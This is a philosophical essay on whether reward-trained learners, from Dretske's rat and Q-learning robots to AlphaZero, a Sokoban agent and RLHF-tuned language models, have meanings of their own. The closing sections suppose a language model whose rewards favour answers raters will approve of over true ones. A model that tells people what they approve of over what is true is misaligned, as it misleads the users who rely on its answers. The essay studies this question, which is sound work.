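In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) considered a reply from Yale to his story of the Chinese room. According to the reply, a robot might really understand things if it had a camera, arms and legs, and a computer inside it made it walk about and hammer nails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this reply as an application of causal theories of reference. On this view, the man in the room can't attach meanings to the symbols because nothing connects them with what they are supposed to represent, and a camera and limbs would provide that connection.

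Searle answers by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out control the motors, but he doesn't know this and keeps matching shapes according to his rules. Searle concludes that the camera only gives the man more symbols, and that the robot has no thoughts.

Searle aimed his example at a program for answering questions about stories, but it extends easily to trial and error. The man now has a table of numbers, a formula for revising it, and an occasional slip of paper with a reward written on it. In the corridor example, the entry for the last move is 0 when the first reward of 1 arrives, so the man works out 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0), crosses out 0 and writes 0.5. After enough trips the robot goes straight to the lamp, but the man still doesn't know there is a lamp.

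People talk as if machines had thoughts, for example when they say that a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle explains that our tools extend our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms that apply to us. In later work he called this "as-if" intentionality and compared it to saying that a lawn is thirsty. Derived intentionality is different, because a stop sign really does mean *stop*, although only because we gave it that meaning, whereas a dry lawn doesn't really want anything. If the robot has only "as-if" intentionality, it has no meaning, not even meaning borrowed from us.

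One reply is that the man is only a part of the learner, and no single cell in a rat's brain knows about the lamp either. Searle answered a similar reply about the original room by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, outdoors. Everything in the system is then in him, and he still understands no Chinese. But this answer works less well against the robot. The man can memorise the table and the formula, but not the wheels, the lamp or the trips that produced the numbers, and on Dretske's theory these help to give the robot's states their content. So he either leaves out something that matters or stays connected to it, in which case the system includes things that are not in him.

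Searle points out that the robot reply gives up the idea that manipulating symbols is enough for thought. Searle's main target was that idea, which Dretske didn't hold. According to the course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Dretske agreed that nobody will make a mind by building something like the Chinese room. He thought engineers could solve the problem by starting with simpler parts that already have original intentionality, which he didn't consider rare. So Searle gives a good reason to think that a formula for revising numbers can't by itself make them about a lamp, but he doesn't show that the formula, the lamp and the history of trips can't do it together.

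To rule that out, Searle needs his further view that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and that a machine would need equivalent powers. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have them. But since he doesn't identify the powers, it is hard to tell whether a robot lacks them. He finds it natural to attribute thoughts to dogs and apes, partly because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. On his view, a boar can presumably think about truffles too, because of its brain rather than because it learned by trial and error.

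### Must the learner be conscious?

Searle argued that a mental state must be able to become conscious, partly because a thought presents its object in a particular way. A thirsty man who knows no chemistry may want water without wanting H2O. Anything he does to get one also gets him the other, so his behaviour can't show which he wants. Searle thought facts about nerve cells couldn't settle it either, and that only the way things appear to a conscious mind could.

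Trial and error similarly leaves open whether a thought means *pad* or *source of charge*, and on this view experience would settle it. Other philosophers, including Terence Horgan and John Tienson, have argued that experience is itself about things, in a way that any creature with the same experiences would share, whatever its surroundings.

Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet suggests that experience alone can't determine what a thought is about, because a thirsty person there and one here could have the same experiences but think about different liquids. Defenders can reply that thoughts have two kinds of content, and that experience determines only the kind that the two people share. Something else, such as each person's history with the local liquid, then has to determine the other kind.

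One can also deny that understanding and consciousness go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that someone might hold that a program could produce understanding without consciousness. Conversely, a robot might have a dog's level of consciousness, with desires and beliefs, and not understand any language. Perhaps nothing can think without being conscious. But this would only limit which creatures have thoughts, and most of what makes their thoughts about one thing rather than another would still need explaining.

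### Other people as the standard

People who ask whether a pupil's meaning is borrowed assume that a teacher could keep the pupil's thoughts from having meaning of their own. On another view, a thought can be right or wrong only because of other people.

In 1982 Kripke published an argument for this that he found in Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, where *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise equals 5. If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. Her past sums fit both meanings. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which one she meant, because she is also disposed to make slips in long sums, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the one she ought to give.

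The boar's past successes likewise fit both a state that means *truffle* and one that means *truffle* until next Tuesday and *acorn* after that.

According to the solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, no fact about the woman by herself settles what she means. We say that she means *plus* because her answers usually agree with ours, and we correct her when they don't. If we consider her by herself, we can't distinguish what is right from what seems right to her. Kripke thought we can still say that Robinson Crusoe follows rules alone on his island, but when we do, we apply our own standards to him, as if he were a member of our community.

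Robert Brandom explains meaning in terms of social practices. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a child says it. For Brandom, only the child's word has content, because it has a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. If she calls a ball red, other speakers treat her as committed to the ball being coloured and not green. They can ask her how she knows, and she can ask them the same. Brandom therefore thinks that original intentionality depends on language, and that creatures without language have at most a derivative kind.

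Davidson, who invented Swampman, had a different argument. When a child reacts to a dog, the causes of her reaction include the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina. It isn't clear why her reaction should be about the dog rather than the light or the pattern. But suppose her mother also reacts to the dog, and each notices the other's reaction. The patterns on their retinas are different, but the two chains of causes meet at the dog. Davidson called this triangulation. He thought it also makes error possible, because sometimes one will react and the other won't. Without such differences, he argued, nobody could have the idea that things may not be as they seem, and a creature without that idea has no beliefs.

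On these views, a learner who had never interacted with other people would have no meanings at all. A parent who says "No, that's a fox" helps to provide a standard that neither the parent nor the child could have had alone.

How convincing this is depends on what it means to correct somebody. If the mother judges that her daughter is wrong, her judgment already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. If she only frowns, it is hard to see why her frown should provide a standard when a hot stove or a fox that runs away doesn't. Adding more people may not help, because Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret the habits of a hundred people who frown at the same things, just as he can reinterpret one person's.

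Groups can also be mistaken. A whole village may take a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. Toribio discusses arguments by the philosopher John Haugeland against confusing what a society accepts with what is objectively correct. Kripke himself denied that what most people would answer determines the correct answer. But then he has explained only when people are entitled to call an answer correct, not what makes it correct.

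Davidson accepted that animals without language have no beliefs. On his view, a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree strictly speaking believes nothing about the tree. This is hard to accept, especially after Buckner's ravens, which seemed to represent whether a rival could see them. Triangulation also may not need a second person. A robot that sees a charging pad and then pushes it has two causal chains that meet at the pad.

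It is harder for a learner on its own to acquire the idea of being mistaken, but perhaps it can be mistaken without that idea. Toribio distinguishes "mindless misrepresentation", for which a properly working system can't be held responsible, from a fuller kind that she calls cognitive error. The social view makes it plausible that being answerable for one's errors depends on other people, but it gives less support to the claim that nothing simpler should be called an error.

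### Something to lose

Enactivists explain minds by what living bodies do in their surroundings, and many of them look for the standard of success in the learner's own life. A boar that learned to avoid food would die, so on this view it has a standard of its own. The corridor robot is no better or worse off whichever cell it learns to seek, so its reward number sets a standard only for the programmer.

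In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard bases a similar view on physics. Some things, such as atoms, last as long as nothing disturbs them, even in complete isolation. A candle flame needs a constant supply of fuel and air, but it helps to maintain itself by staying hot enough to burn, melting and vaporising the wax, and drawing in fresh oxygen. Bickhard says whatever helps to keep such a process going serves a function for it. A bacterium can also change what it does to keep itself going. It swims when heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less.

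On this account, things have functions because of what they do now. Bickhard objects to theories that base functions on history. He uses Millikan's counterpart of Swampman, a lion that comes into existence by chance as an exact copy of one in the zoo. On Millikan's theory, the new lion's organs have no functions because they lack the right history. Yet they work just as well as the zoo lion's, so Bickhard concludes that functions of Millikan's kind make no difference to what an animal does. He makes the same objection to Dretske's functions, which depend on learning. On Bickhard's own account, the new lion's heart has a function as soon as it helps to keep the lion alive.

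This may explain why food matters to a boar, but mistakes often have nothing to do with staying alive. A smoker who reaches into an empty pocket for his cigarettes is mistaken about what is in the pocket, even though finding them would have been bad for him. An enactivist can reply that only a living thing can make mistakes, even if some of them don't threaten its life. But then something other than having a life to lose must determine what the smoker's thought is about, and what he has learned about pockets and cigarettes is a good candidate.

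It is also unclear what counts as having something to lose. Suppose an engineer fits the pad robot with a circuit that wipes its memory if the battery runs flat. The robot now needs charge to keep what it has learned, but it learns about pads exactly as before. Enactivists might say that this isn't enough, because the robot doesn't build or repair itself as an animal does. They would then need to explain why self-repair should affect whether a state can be wrong about a pad.

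### Errors the learner can find for itself

Bickhard also requires that a thinker be able to detect its own errors, at least sometimes. Otherwise it could not use them to guide its behaviour or learn from them. But according to a traditional sceptical argument, nobody can detect their own errors, because to check whether a thought is true, you would have to step outside your own mind and compare the thought with the world.

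Bickhard avoids this problem by comparing what a creature is prepared for with what happens next. When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly, it is ready for the action to go in a certain way. If the action goes differently, the frog's readiness was wrong, and the frog can detect this without an outside point of view. More complicated thoughts involve more complicated expectations. A child who thinks of a toy block expects it to show its other side if she turns it over, and to still do so after a night in the toy box.

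A Q-learner can detect some errors in this way. Suppose the corridor robot has learned to expect a reward of 1 for its last move, and somebody removes the lamp, so the reward is 0. The error in its formula is 0 − 1 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5. The robot has detected an error only in its expectation about reward. To detect that the lamp is missing, it would need expectations about lamps, like those Buckner's networks might develop when they predict their next input.

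So a learner can detect errors without having a life to lose. A living thing can also make an error that it can't detect. Suppose a chemical that isn't food makes a bacterium swim towards it. This does the bacterium no good, but perhaps nothing in the bacterium registers that before it starves.

Another of Bickhard's objections to Dretske revives the charge of borrowed meaning. Dretske holds that C comes to control the rat's lever pressing because of what C indicates. Bickhard says this "because" can't be causal, since the rat has no access to the correlation between C and the lamp. Only an observer who could see both would know about it. He takes Dretske to mean that C represents the lamp because this is part of the best explanation of the rat's behavior. In that case C's content would be borrowed from whoever gives the explanation, even if the rat had never had a trainer, and we would have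 to ask where that person's thoughts get their content.

But one thing can explain another without anyone explaining it. A burst pipe explains why the floor is wet before the plumber arrives. The rat also doesn't need access to a correlation to be affected by it. A path over a moor may lead to a ford because people who walked that way got across the river. That fact affects the grass even though the grass has no access to it. Similarly, the lamp was on when pressing brought food, and the food strengthened the connection from C.

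Bickhard is right that the rat can't consult its history to find out what C means, but people are often in the same position. If Putnam was right, people who lived before modern chemistry had thoughts about H2O, although they couldn't have told it from the liquid on the distant planet. It is too much to demand that a thinker have access to everything that fixes the content of its thoughts. A more reasonable requirement is that it can sometimes find out that something has gone wrong, which many trial-and-error learners can do.

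### Directed at truffles without being right about them

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin accept that creatures without language can be directed at things in the world, but deny that this involves content. They call it Ur-intentionality, and it is supposed to occur in basic forms of cognition that we share with those creatures (Soutif and Márquez 2021). A history of selection or learning might explain why a boar seeks out truffles and not stones, and even how its search can go wrong, but it wouldn't give the boar a state that is true or false. Hutto and Myin think content in that sense comes only with social practices in which people make claims.

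Hutto and Myin call the difficulty of explaining content in naturalistic terms the Hard Problem of Content. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) argues that the two treat separate demands as one. Hutto and Myin want a theory to explain how a state can be true or false, and how it can represent the same thing in different ways.

Suppose Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and isn't much affected. Later the grocer tells Fred that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset. Twain and Clemens were the same man, so both beliefs are about the same death. Hutto and Myin argue that a history of selection can't explain such differences, because whatever happened to Clemens happened to Twain.

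Mann and Pain reply that the difference needn't lie in the content. On Millikan's theory, Fred has two mental structures for the man. One becomes active when he hears the name "Twain", and the other when he hears the name "Clemens" or meets his neighbour in the street. The two beliefs are true under the same conditions, but they affect Fred differently because they use different structures. Rupert adapts a similar account from Fodor to explain how someone can refuse to look for Hesperus in the morning but willingly look for Phosphorus, when both are Venus. This reply also offers an explanation of the Oedipus case, which Lockery and Stich used against Dretske.

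The demand for truth and falsity matters more for the boar. Something whose function is to correlate with truffles can fail to do so, but Hutto and Myin deny that this makes it false. Its function may be only to guide behaviour, not to represent how things are.

Mann and Pain concede that this may be a problem for Dretske, since he starts with a correlation and adds a function to it. They defend Millikan's theory instead. On her theory, selection has fitted two parts to each other, one that produces a signal and one that responds to it. A signal is false if it doesn't match the conditions that the response requires, and its falsity explains why the response fails.

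Trial and error can produce the same arrangement. Mann and Pain count it as a selection process that creates functions, and note that Skyrms's framework has the same structure as Millikan's. In Skyrms's two-state game, learning created the match between signal 1 and state A by fitting the sensing part and the acting part to each other, rather than starting from a correlation. A signal that doesn't match the state usually makes the act fail, so Skyrms's agent is a better answer to Hutto and Myin than Dretske's rat is.

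Hutto and Myin could agree with all of this and still refuse to call the signal false. Mann and Pain worry that the disagreement would then be purely verbal. *Behaviourism Redux* makes the stronger objection that philosophers have tried intentionality without content before, and that it doesn't work.

Haugeland gave a reason to think the disagreement is about more than words. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most poisonous butterflies where they live are yellow. Their yellow detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, so all the birds avoid some edible striped butterflies too. Haugeland denied that they mistake the stripes for yellow. Only the way the detector normally works could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to the stripes as well. He thought a creature could be objectively wrong only if it was committed to things having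 stable features. People show this commitment when they check a butterfly's colour in several ways, such as by eye, with an instrument or by chemical analysis.

Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might itself depend on functions, including those that come from learning. A defender of Dretske could exclude the striped butterflies for the same reason as the viceroys, but would still face the usual choice between *yellow* and *poisonous*. A learner that pushes a pad and then tests its voltage also checks the same thing in more than one way, which at least begins to meet Haugeland's demand.

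### Rupert's defence of representations

Rupert answers a different objection, which he attributes to Hutto and Myin and to the philosopher William Ramsey. Indication and similar relations occur everywhere, including in thermostats and the immune system. The critics ask why these relations should produce mental representations in a brain if they don't in those other places. Rupert points out that electrostatic forces also occur everywhere and play a part in how cells copy information from DNA, yet nobody concludes that molecular biology has no distinctive subject.

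For Rupert, an indicator becomes a mental representation under three conditions:

- It belongs to a system whose parts work together to produce intelligent behaviour.
- It helps to guide that behaviour towards the thing it tracks.
- It does so through processes distinctive of cognition, such as learning by adjusting connections that led to an error.

A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions. Rupert thinks the critics have paid too little attention to the role of reinforcement learning in Dretske's theory. Ramsey had imagined a man who plants a tree for its shade. The man exploits a regular connection between trees and shade, but he gets no information from the tree. Rupert looks instead at a state in the man that responds to coolness, among other things. If this state once led him under a tree, and the shade strengthened the state's connection with moving towards shady places, then on Dretske's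 theory the state can come to represent coolness and later help to explain why he plants a tree.

Rupert also explains why scientists might need to say that a state is wrong. Suppose a woman has a state that usually guides how she behaves towards her friend John, and one day it makes her say "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. We could say that the state means *John or Tom* and that she made no mistake. That interpretation fits what has happened so far but would probably predict her future behaviour badly, a problem statisticians call over-fitting.

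Rupert makes a good case that his opponents can't rule out representations in advance. He doesn't claim to have shown that human minds contain any, though he would bet that they do. Hutto and Myin could reply that the woman's state is directed at John and has misfired, which might predict her behaviour equally well. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* takes that approach to perception. It treats information as meaningful because it offers an animal opportunities to act, but not as true or false. It is hard to see what experiment could decide between these descriptions for simple learners. If a state can fail to match the world, and the mismatch explains why an action failed, there is little reason not to call the mismatch a mistake.

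### Which objections concern teachers?

We can check whether an objection concerns teachers by comparing learners with and without them. The table shows what each view seems to imply about five learners. The solitary child grew up alone, and the last robot has the same reward as the one before it, but nobody arranged that reward.

| What content requires | Taught child | Solitary child | Boar | Robot with a chosen reward | Robot with an accidental reward |
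|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right causal powers (Searle) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Consciousness | yes | yes | if conscious | only if conscious | only if conscious |
| Shared norms or triangulation | yes | no, or only by our standards | no, or only by our standards | no, or only by our standards | no, or only by our standards |
| A life to lose | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Claim-making (Hutto and Myin) | yes | only directedness | only directedness | at most directedness | at most directedness |

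None of these views treats the two robots differently. The complaint that a reward number sets no standard for the robot doesn't depend on there being a programmer, because the robot would have no more to lose if the reward had come about by accident. Bickhard objects that Dretske's rat depends on an observer, but that observer explains the rat's behaviour and did not teach the rat, so the objection would apply equally to a rat with a trainer and a rat without one.

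Only the social view and Hutto and Myin's view distinguish between the two children, and both favour the one with teachers. If these views are right, other people are part of what gives the taught child's thoughts their content, not just a cause of it. But these people contribute by responding to her and correcting her, not by silently having a lesson in mind. They also depend on such a community for the content of their own thoughts, so she hasn't borrowed hers from somebody who could have had it alone.

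## What do AI systems trained by reward show?

Most of the learners in these arguments have been small, imaginary or both. Engineers have also trained much larger systems by reward, and researchers can record everything that happens inside them as they run, which nobody can do with a boar.

How much an AI system relies on people depends on which of four things they supply: examples to imitate, a reward, an encoding that turns its surroundings into numbers, and the surroundings themselves.

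| What people supply | Game player that learns by playing itself | Language model tuned on people's preferences | Language model rewarded by automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | none | a vast amount of human writing | a vast amount of human writing |
| Reward | the result of the game | people's choices between answers | a program's verdict on the final answer |
| Encoding | the board as an array of numbers | text cut into words and parts of words | text cut into words and parts of words |
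| Surroundings | the rules, written as a program | questions that people might ask | problems with answers that a program can check |

### Go without human games

The simplest form of Q-learning, the method behind CLARION, keeps a separate estimate for every combination of a situation and an action. Taddeo and Floridi wrote in 2005 that Q-learning works only if the number of combinations is manageable, and that "A game like Go is already too complex". They were right about a simple table, since a Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, a number with 173 digits. Later systems replaced the table with a neural network, which can give a sensible estimate for a new position after training on similar ones.

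In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Lyre (2020), in *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that AlphaGo first learned from a database of human moves and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human moves and beat AlphaGo 100 games to none in 2017. Late that year DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

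Programmers still gave each of these systems the rules of its game. Those rules determine who has won, so they also fixed the reward, and nobody had to judge individual moves. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that some learners of this kind start with a perfect model of their world and can use it to plan. AlphaZero can work out exactly what the board will look like after any move, whereas a boar has to dig to find out what digging will do.

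AlphaZero trained by playing against a copy of itself, which was not trying to teach it anything. The programmers intended it to learn chess. But if a coding error had let bishops jump over other pieces, AlphaZero would have learned something different, and its estimates of who was winning would have been right or wrong by the program's actual rules, as with the mistyped reward in the corridor. Although people made this environment, it responds to moves by fixed rules and without thought, just as soil responds to digging.

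### What four grandmasters learned

Human chess players use concepts such as king safety and control of the centre. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's network and found many strong correspondences. None of these concepts was in the network before training, and AlphaZero had never seen a human game. So a learner without a chess teacher can learn many of the distinctions that chess teachers teach.

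A search that starts from human concepts will miss any that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find those. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity, which they wrote as a list of numbers, *v*. In any position, AlphaZero's search produces one line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower. If *z*⁺ is the network's activity at some step of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ is its activity at the same step of a worse line, then *v* has to satisfy

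*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) would pass, since 3 is more than 1, but (0, 1) would fail, since 1 is less than 2. Schut and colleagues looked for directions with few non-zero entries, to leave out whatever was irrelevant. (For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.)

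Many directions that pass such a test are useless, so the researchers checked whether each concept could help another learner. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those directions could be rebuilt about as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's, which left fewer than twenty of every thousand candidates.

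Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
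| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because only four players took part and some puzzles may have been harder than others. They add that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves.

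That last worry is the disjunction problem again. A player who has studied four puzzles may have learned the concept that AlphaZero's network represents, or the rule *look for a quiet move that improves a piece*, or the rule *look for whatever a human wouldn't play*. The researchers can't settle this by saying what they meant to teach, because they don't know exactly what the concepts are. They describe one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies. If the grandmasters did acquire new concepts, the content didn't come from anyone who already had it in mind.

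An earlier version of AlphaZero received instructive feedback in the form of the final version's preferred moves. In 50 passes through a small set of positions, it learned what would have taken it between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps to learn by self-play. The final version learned by trial and error and the earlier version learned by copying it, but neither had a teacher with thoughts about chess, unless AlphaZero itself has such thoughts.

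The experiments show that AlphaZero's network contains directions that are associated with its preferred plans and carry information another learner can use. A longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also reports that amplifying a concept's direction shifts AlphaZero's play towards that concept. We can't tell from these results whether the direction represents a feature of the position or something like *the sort of line that has led to wins*.

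The presence of human concepts in a network doesn't show how it learned. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a grandmaster-level network that treats chess as a prediction task. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers are responsible for its strong play, so what makes the network good at chess seems to be further from textbook concepts.

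### A plan inside a puzzle solver

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that learned to solve these puzzles by reward. The network is "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a separate model for predicting the results of its moves. Ashton and Franklin describe such agents as looking up an action that suits the situation, without reflection. But this agent plays better if it gets extra time to compute before it moves, which suggests that it may be doing more than looking up actions.

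Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 250 million moves. They then asked two questions about each square of the grid:

- Will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction?
- Will it push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode.

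The researchers tried to read the answers from the network with a probe, a simple formula that takes the 32 numbers at the matching place in one layer and scores each possible answer. The probe has only 160 adjustable weights, so it can hardly compute a route itself. The researchers fitted the probes to 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. For comparison, they fitted similar probes to the numbers describing the board.

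Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the answer for most squares is "never". If it were the answer for nine squares in ten, a probe that always gave that answer would be right 90 per cent of the time without any information about the route. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, which scores each of the five answers separately and averages the scores. The probe that always answers "never" would get about 0.95 for "never" and 0 for the other four, or 0.19 overall. The probes that read the network had far higher macro F1 scores than those that read the board.

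The answers for all the squares together make up a route, and the researchers could watch it develop. In one puzzle, the agent started with a short route for a box, dropped it because it wouldn't work, and built a longer one. It extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, a method no programmer had given it.

A probe can find information that a system doesn't use, just as a doctor can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray of her hand even though the patient doesn't use her bones to tell her age. So it matters that Bush and colleagues also altered the activity that encoded a plan and could steer the agent into carrying out a different one. The states correlated with later events on the board and helped control what the agent did. Since the agent acquired these states while learning from reward, the case looks much like Dretske's recruitment, though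 the experiments don't prove that the states came to help control the agent's behavior because of what they indicated.

It is harder to say when such a state is mistaken. If the agent gives up a plan to push a box to the left, the earlier state may have been a false prediction, or it may have been a plan that changed, and dropping a plan doesn't make it false. The short route that wouldn't work is a better candidate for an error. If the agent was treating the route as open when it was blocked, it was wrong about the board, regardless of what Bush or anyone else thought.

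The researchers supplied the word "box". For the agent's purposes, a state that means *this box will move left* is no different from one that means *this entry in the array will move left*, because a box in this version of Sokoban is just entries in an array.

### A world made of pixels

Lyre raises this worry about another DeepMind system, the Deep Q-Network, which combined Q-learning with a neural network to play old Atari video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a racket to knock bricks out of a wall. The network learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it removes many bricks at once. A human player sees rackets, balls and walls on the screen. The network has never dealt with any of these, and Lyre points out that it only ever receives patterns of pixels.

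He thinks this matters less than it seems to, because there are two ways to have a meaning. The word "tree" refers to things outside language, and grammar can't tell anyone which things. A knight in chess gets its meaning from its role in the game, and it doesn't refer to anything. A network can learn the role of the ball in Breakout without ever meeting a real ball, and in Go or chess there is nothing more to learn. Lyre therefore allows these systems meaning of the second kind but not the first. (Someone who thinks that rules need a shared practice would, as he says, deny that AlphaGo plays Go at all.)

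The complaint about pixels can't be quite right as it stands, because every learner meets the world only through its senses. A boar, too, has only ever met smells, tastes and pressures. The pixels in Breakout also have a cause behind them, since the game program stores the ball's position and speed, which determine where the ball will appear next. Suppose the screen briefly left the ball out, and a state in the network kept tracking where it should be and moved the racket there. That would be a reason to say that the state was about more than the pixels, just as the peephole experiment was a reason to say that ravens represent more than a gaze. The state would be about a position stored in a computer. Calling that position a ball is our interpretation, but the state could be about the position without getting its content from anyone.

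The encoding, which the engineers supplied, is a more serious problem. The Sokoban agent received seven numbers for each square that specified what was there, so it didn't have to interpret pixels. Like the sensing part in Skyrms's game, it started with the relevant differences already marked. Taddeo and Floridi, who objected when a programmer supplied a coordinate system, would presumably object to this too. But the engineers gave the agent only the difference between a box and a wall, not their names for the two, just as the robot was never given the label "pad detector".

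### What a language model gets from text

Language models depend much more on people. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a model first learns to predict text. It turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, predicts what comes next, compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts its connections. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The feedback at this stage is instructive, because text written by people supplies the right answer.

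A language model seems to be in the same position as Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary. The model learns how words go with other words, but nothing obviously connects the word "horse" with horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, because the model works with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. Lyre argues that translation programs refer to the world indirectly, because the people who wrote the texts they learn from had dealings with it.

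Whether that makes the content borrowed depends on how the text is connected to the world. Suppose a lighthouse keeper records each day as X or O, where X stands for fog. By coincidence, a keeper on another coast writes the same sequence, but his X stands for a visit from the supply boat. A program that learned to continue the sequence would end up the same from either log. If its state for X is about fog in one case and boats in the other, the difference can only come from the log's origin, and the obvious candidate is what the keeper meant by X.

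But an automatic fog detector could have printed the first log. Its X's would have correlated with fog, as tracks in the snow do with animals, without anybody meaning anything by them. A model trained on that log might be connected to fog only through this correlation, and perhaps the same is true of a model trained on a careful keeper's log. Novels, lies and jokes, however, don't reliably correlate with the events they describe, and it is hard to see what could connect their words to the world except what people mean by them. The internet is full of all three, so the charge that a model trained on a large part of it borrows its meanings is much stronger than the same charge against AlphaZero.

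### Are raters teachers?

Many models then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second network learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is about

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A is 50 per cent if the two scores are equal, 73 per cent if A's score is higher by 1, and 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. The language model then produces new answers and receives the second network's scores as rewards. These rewards are evaluative feedback, and no person needs to be present when the model receives them.

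Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models, particularly those trained by reward, have causal and historical relations to the world that can give their inner states meaning of their own. They distinguish this from four other kinds of grounding, such as having senses and a body or sharing a language with other speakers. They think a model trained only on text may have these relations, and that adding pictures to the training doesn't guarantee them. They don't claim that any model understands what it says.

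An example shows why rewards might make this difference. Suppose a model has read many texts that wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia. While learning to predict text, it does best by naming Sydney wherever the writer probably did. But if raters check the facts and prefer answers that name Canberra, the rewards will strengthen whichever states lead to that answer. The fact that Canberra is the capital then helps explain why those states control what the model writes. This is the kind of history that Dretske required, and it gives the states the function of tracking the world as well as other people's sentences.

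A rater who prefers true answers because she wants the model to give them is a teacher in the strict sense. But, as with the two parents and the word "dog", it is hard to see how her intention could affect the model's states. If a second rater cared only about whether answers sound confident but happened to make the same choices, the model would turn out the same.

The raters' judgments affect the model's training, though their intentions do not. If every rater believed that Sydney was Australia's capital, the model would be rewarded for saying so. It is therefore uncertain what the model's states keep track of. Approval always raises the reward, but truth raises it only when the raters recognise it. The test of what explains success therefore seems to favour *an answer that raters will approve of* over *a true answer*, just as it seemed to favour *what the handler takes for a truffle*. Defenders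 can reply that the raters mostly approve of answers about capitals because they are true, so truth explains the approval. The frog's success had a similar chain of explanations, from the small dark thing to the fly and then to food, and it is no easier here to decide which explanation fixes the meaning.

Even if approval is the right link, the content isn't necessarily borrowed, because a state can be about approval without getting its meaning from anyone's approval. For example, a politician who wonders what the voters will like is thinking about their opinions, but the voters don't give her thought its content by interpreting it.

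*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether an agent is pursuing an outcome. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. So we could arrange for "Sydney" to earn as much approval as "Canberra" and see whether the model became indifferent between them. If it did, it had been answering "Canberra" to get approval. This would tell us about the model's goal, but it wouldn't settle whether the content of its thoughts is its own, because the mushroom picker's case showed that the goal can come from somebody else while the content doesn't.

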